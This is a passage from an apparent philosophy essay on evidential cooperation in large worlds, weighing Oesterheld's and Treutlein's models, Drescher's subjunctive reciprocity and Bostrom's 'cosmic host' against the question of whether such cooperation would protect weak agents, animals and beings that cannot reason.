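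In this kind of cooperation, an agent helps the suffering animals in her world because someone in another possible world cares about them, even though she doesn't and they can offer her nothing. This improves on bargains between neighbours, where a victim needed an advocate with some influence over the oppressor.

In an idealised case where all the agents choose the same way, Oesterheld finds that each should help another agent's cause whenever that cause would gain more than her own would lose. This sounds utilitarian, but agents in different positions still have to settle how much each one's values count. Oesterheld argues that they should all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. If each gave extra weight to her own values, they would miss some chances to help one another at little loss to their own values.

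A rich agent could refuse a compromise that gives everyone's aims equal weight. If a millionaire with 90 units of resources and a beggar with 10 agreed to spend 50 units on each person's aims, the millionaire's aims would lose 40 units, so she would do better to stay out. Oesterheld therefore looks for weights that give everyone the same gains from the compromise. These weights would probably be proportional to the resources each agent contributes. A billionaire's interests would then count for orders of magnitude more than a beggar's, which Oesterheld acknowledges most people would consider unethical.

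The beggar could get better terms if the millionaire chose the weights as though she didn't yet know she was rich. That would be updateless choice again, and she would still have to decide how much of her other knowledge to set aside.

Oesterheld's theory has a looser requirement for reciprocity, so an agent may have reason to help someone who could never help it. For example, people who reason alike might stand in a long line, where each can either keep $2 or give $5 to the next person. Nobody can repay the person who gave to her, so ordinary trade would never start. But if you don't know where you are in the line, giving is evidence that the person before you gave too. You can therefore expect to receive $5 if you give up $2.

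However, only fellow cooperators stand to benefit. Oesterheld thinks we gain nothing by helping agents who don't reason this way. If we leave them out, that is evidence that other cooperators do too, but this doesn't hurt us, because we are cooperators.

### Treutlein's bargaining model

Oesterheld leaves open exactly which compromise distant agents would choose. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) treats the choice as a bargaining problem in which each agent is uncertain about the others' values and circumstances.

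Treutlein thinks the agents could settle on the Nash solution. Since they can't talk, they need a Schelling point, an option that each can expect the others to pick because it stands out. The Nash solution may stand out to reasoners anywhere because it follows from a few plausible axioms. It also leaves nobody worse off than they would be without a compromise. Methods that add up everyone's utilities after putting them on a common scale can leave someone worse off, as equal weights did with the millionaire.

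The Nash solution is one of many possible outcomes. Treutlein proves that any outcome that improves on the agents' uncoordinated choices, without making anyone worse off, can be an equilibrium among agents who treat their own choices as evidence of what the others will choose. The theory therefore allows agreements that are good for weaker agents but doesn't require them, as with repeated trade between neighbours.

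The gains also depend on what agents believe about one another. Suppose two groups have different aims, each agent has one unit of resources, and an agent who spends x units on an aim produces √x units of value. The table shows how much an agent should spend on the other group's aim when both groups hold the same belief about how common the other is.

| Belief about how many other agents have the other aim | Share to spend on that aim | Gain from cooperating |
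|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The gain from cooperating falls much faster than an agent's estimate of how common the other group is, because an agent who thinks the group is rare expects little help from it and also has less reason to help it. Treutlein finds that the gain falls more slowly when the value of resources grows with their logarithm. Still, an agent may take its own values as evidence that such values are common, and if every group does this, the groups will offer one another very little.

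Another difficulty is that some agents can sometimes do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating only among themselves, as Treutlein shows. Two groups may also cooperate in a way that leaves a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

It is also unclear whether threats should affect the terms of cooperation. Treutlein thinks coercion ought to be irrelevant because distant agents can't threaten each other openly. But they can't negotiate openly either, and they are still supposed to work out what negotiation would have produced. If they imagine a negotiation with threats, an agent able to do terrible things may get better terms without ever making a threat. Treutlein leaves the question open.

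### From correlation to morality

Gary Drescher tried to base moral conduct on this kind of reasoning before Oesterheld did. According to Oesterheld, Drescher calls it subjunctive reciprocity in *Good and Real* (2006). You treat others well because, if you do, those who can help or harm you are more likely to treat you well, even if your conduct has no effect on them. Drescher thought this gave egoists a reason to behave altruistically towards people on Earth, and saw it as a way to derive an "ought" from an "is".

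Oesterheld disagrees on both points. There are relatively few people on Earth, and most of them don't reason superrationally, so an egoist can infer little from his own kindness about how they will behave. The argument also starts from an "ought", namely that the egoist should pursue his own interests. Oesterheld compares him to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic because the authorities punish anyone who doesn't. The threat of punishment is a good reason to go to Mass, but it doesn't prove that Catholicism is true.

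### A chain of three

A simpler argument for sparing the weak applies even to egoists. Almost any agent may one day be at the mercy of a stronger one, so it has reason to support a policy of restraint. Suppose Giant has the same power over Big that Big has over Little. Giant can gain 3 happy days by plundering Big, who would lose 10, and Big can do the same to Little. If all three reason alike, Big will plunder Little only if Giant also plunders Big, which would leave Big 7 days worse off than if both held back.

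| | All plunder | All show restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Giant | +3 | 0 |
| Big | 3 − 10 = −7 | 0 |
| Little | −10 | 0 |
| Average | −4.7 | 0 |

If none of them knows his position, each should choose restraint. Plundering would be evidence that the others plunder too, in which case each of them loses 4.7 happy days on average.

Now suppose they know their positions. Big gives up 3 days by sparing Little, and he would lose 10 if Giant plundered him. So Big should spare Little if doing so raises the chance that Giant will spare him by more than 30 percentage points. But Giant knows he has nobody to fear, so he plunders Big. Big can foresee this, so he might as well plunder Little. The giving in Oesterheld's line of givers stops in the same way once people know their places in it, because the first person has nobody to receive from.

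Giant might not be sure that he is the strongest. Let q be the probability he assigns to someone stronger having him at their mercy, and suppose that this stronger agent is 80 per cent likely to do whatever Giant does. If Giant spares Big, his own risk of being plundered falls from 0.8q to 0.2q. This saves him 6q happy days on average, so restraint is worth more than 3 happy days to him if q is above one half.

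A being that has searched its galaxy for a billion years and found no equal will assign a much lower q. If q is one in a thousand, Giant should show restraint only if he could lose more than 5,000 happy days to a stronger agent. The argument is therefore weakest for the agents with the most power to do harm. It also requires any agent stronger than Giant to be uncertain whether it is the strongest. Otherwise, Giant's own restraint gives him no reason to expect restraint from that agent.

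Oesterheld imagines the leader of a civilisation that comes across a much more primitive one, whose people still die of diseases that the leader's machines could cure instantly. The leader's advisers want to destroy these people and take their resources. Oesterheld thinks the leader should refuse if other civilisations' decisions are likely enough to match the leader's. The case for refusing is stronger because most civilisations in this example hide, so nobody knows which is strongest. If they all advertised their power, the strongest would learn that it was safe, like Mr. 100 after the census.

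Even an agent strong enough to rule everything within its reach is powerless in regions it can never reach. If it cares what happens in those regions, it has something to gain from cooperating with agents there, however safe it is at home. This seems to me the best reason to think the strongest agent might cooperate. But it gives that agent a reason to promote its partners' values, which might not include sparing the weak.

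### Whether the correlation is strong enough

Oesterheld accepts that our choices are probably weak evidence about what any particular distant agent will do, but there may be very many such agents. Suppose only one in ten thousand is responsive to this reasoning, and that this leaves a billion agents. If our cooperation raises the probability that each of them cooperates by 1 percentage point, we can expect 10 million more cooperators.

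Large numbers of agents don't settle whether we should cooperate, because some of those agents share our values. Our cooperation is evidence that they will cooperate too, and so spend less on what we care about. Suppose there are a million agents, and 10,000 of them, including you, share your values. Each agent can spend $1 on its own values or $3 split evenly among everyone's values. Your choice makes each agent who shares your values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same, and each of the others 0.1 percentage points more likely.

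Keeping the dollar is evidence that about 20 more agents with your values will keep theirs, so your values gain about $21. Sharing is evidence that about 1,010 more agents will share, and your values get 3 cents from each contribution, including yours, for a total of about $30, so sharing is better. But if your evidential influence on agents with other values were half as great, sharing would be worth only about $15, and keeping the dollar would be better. Doubling your influence both on agents who share your values and on those who don't would barely change the comparison.

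So we need to know how much evidence our choices give us about what agents with different values will do, compared with agents who share our values. Nobody has a good way to measure this. The comparison also matters for the weak, because a strong agent's reasoning may most closely resemble that of other strong agents. If they have the same tastes, its restraint is mainly evidence that they too will miss out on what they want, so this kind of cooperation gives it little reason to spare the weak.

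### Norms for strangers and for the powerful

Defenders of acausal normalcy expect distant agents to agree on general norms more readily than on particular trades. "Acausal" means without physical contact. They suggest that many agents could independently arrive at simple norms, already familiar to us, about respecting boundaries such as skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Such norms would rule out invading a weaker civilisation.

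Agents could also converge on norms that have nothing to do with welfare. One critic imagined that if most civilisations hated logarithmic spirals, there could be a norm against them that we have never suspected. The same critic wondered whether more advanced agents would count humans as members of their society, or might already class us as defectors because of how we treat animals.

Bostrom has proposed that the universe may have a "cosmic host", an entity or group whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilisations, the makers of a simulation we live in, or beings like those that religions describe. Bostrom thinks we may have prudential and perhaps moral reasons to respect its norms, and that a superintelligent AI might help us discover them.

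In 2026 a critic listed the assumptions behind this proposal. Advanced civilisations would have to be rational in a sense we would recognise, and to coordinate even if messages between them took thousands of years. They would need stable preferences about places they don't control, and those preferences would have to give us reasons to act. A superintelligence would also have to be able to discover those preferences. Each assumption depends on the ones before it, and any of them could be false. Some civilisations might hide from the others, have no interest in what happens elsewhere, or shut down for billions of years until the universe was colder and computing took less energy.

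The critic also distinguished norms from domination. A norm lasts because several parties expect one another to follow it, whereas a dominant party can impose a rule while giving up almost nothing. If the cosmic host is far stronger than everyone else, its preferences may be no more than orders. We might be wise to obey them, but the man on the island could also tell his captive that it is wise to obey him.

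### Cruel agents at the table

Decision theory applies to agents with cruel aims too. Oesterheld imagines a donation game for twenty sadists who want only to torture people and receive hours with a slave instead of money. With the numbers from Hofstadter's game, each sadist gets 5 hours if all defect and 38 if all cooperate. The sadists should cooperate, which raises the total from 100 hours of torture to 760.

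In a wider compromise, agents who hate torture would also have influence. Oesterheld expects nearly all value systems to treat war, suffering and early death as bad, so the sadists may be heavily outweighed. But this depends on which agents exist and how much power they have. If the agents who object to torturing a captive have twice the weight of those who enjoy it, but each hour of torture counts as −1 for the objectors and +3 for the sadists, the weighted sum is 2 × (−1) + 3 = 1. The captive's agony affects this sum only through the objectors' −1, so the compromise allows the torture.

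The others might want to exclude the sadists. On Oesterheld's theory, this has a drawback, because agents who exclude cooperators they dislike have evidence that others will exclude them for similar reasons. A utilitarian can deny the sadists' wishes special protection without this worry, because the suffering the sadists cause already counts against those wishes.

### A being that can never bargain

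A creature could feel pain as bad as any person's but be unable to reason about its choices. If no version of it in any world has ever made an agreement or thought about what another agent would do, a superrational agent has no evident reason to include it in the bargain.

Oesterheld acknowledges that young children and most or all animals don't reason superrationally. Alice, a committed causal decision theorist who would defect even against her own copy, doesn't either. Oesterheld still cares about all of them, and concludes that superrationality and ordinary morality differ strongly on who matters.

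A powerful agent that cares nothing for the creature could still have a reason to spare it, if enough other cooperators object to harming such creatures. Oesterheld describes a distant civilisation in which billions of happy, artistic beings enslave or kill trillions of less intelligent ones every year. Many agents who care about such distant strangers would probably care about the less intelligent ones too, and would think badly of this civilisation. By the same reasoning, other cooperators may object to how we treat animals.

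But the creature, like the captive, is then safe only as long as its advocates care about it. If they cared just as much about there being no logarithmic spirals, the agent would have the same kind of reason to erase a spiral as it has to protect the creature.

A powerful agent could instead consider that it might have been the creature. As with Big and Little, even a small chance of having been the creature could be reason enough to stop if the creature is in terrible agony and the agent is only slightly amused.

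But it is hard to see why an agent would have any chance of being the creature. An agent can be unsure which of many similar reasoners it is, but the creature isn't one of them. To include the creature, the agent would have to treat every being that can feel as one it might be. That assumes from the start that such feelings matter, as does including the creature behind the veil of ignorance.

This argument works better for people who have lost the ability to reason, since a powerful person may worry about developing dementia or a brain injury himself. That worry gives him no motive to protect a deer, which has never been able to reason.

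The remaining possibility is that agents adopt a rule broad enough to cover the creature. Suppose Big could gain 3 happy days by tormenting the creature. He can adopt a rule of sparing everyone weaker than him, or a narrower rule of sparing only those who reason as he does. Both rules protect Little, and both would protect Big if Giant followed them, but the narrower rule also lets Big torment the creature and gain the 3 happy days.

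Big should prefer the broad rule only if he fears that Giant will draw the line above him. Giant may find Big's thinking as crude as Big finds the creature's. With 10 happy days at stake, Big does better with the broad rule if choosing the narrow one would make Giant more than 30 percentage points more likely to leave him out. This is conceivable, since an agent that looks for convenient places to draw a line has evidence that stronger agents do the same. But Oesterheld thinks agents can safely draw the line at fellow cooperators, because every cooperator knows she is included.

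A norm about boundaries might cover the creature more easily, since its skin is a boundary. But it would also cover firewalls and national borders, which feel nothing. And it wouldn't require anyone to help a deer dying slowly of disease if no one had crossed the deer's boundaries. A rule against causing or ignoring severe suffering would fit both cases better, but someone has to see why the rule should be about suffering.

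Even if fear of Giant led Big to adopt that rule, he would be keeping it for the wrong kind of reason, like the attacker in the alley. Suppose Big learned that Giant would never mistake a fellow reasoner for a mere animal. Big could then go back to tormenting the creature, which would be in as much pain as before.
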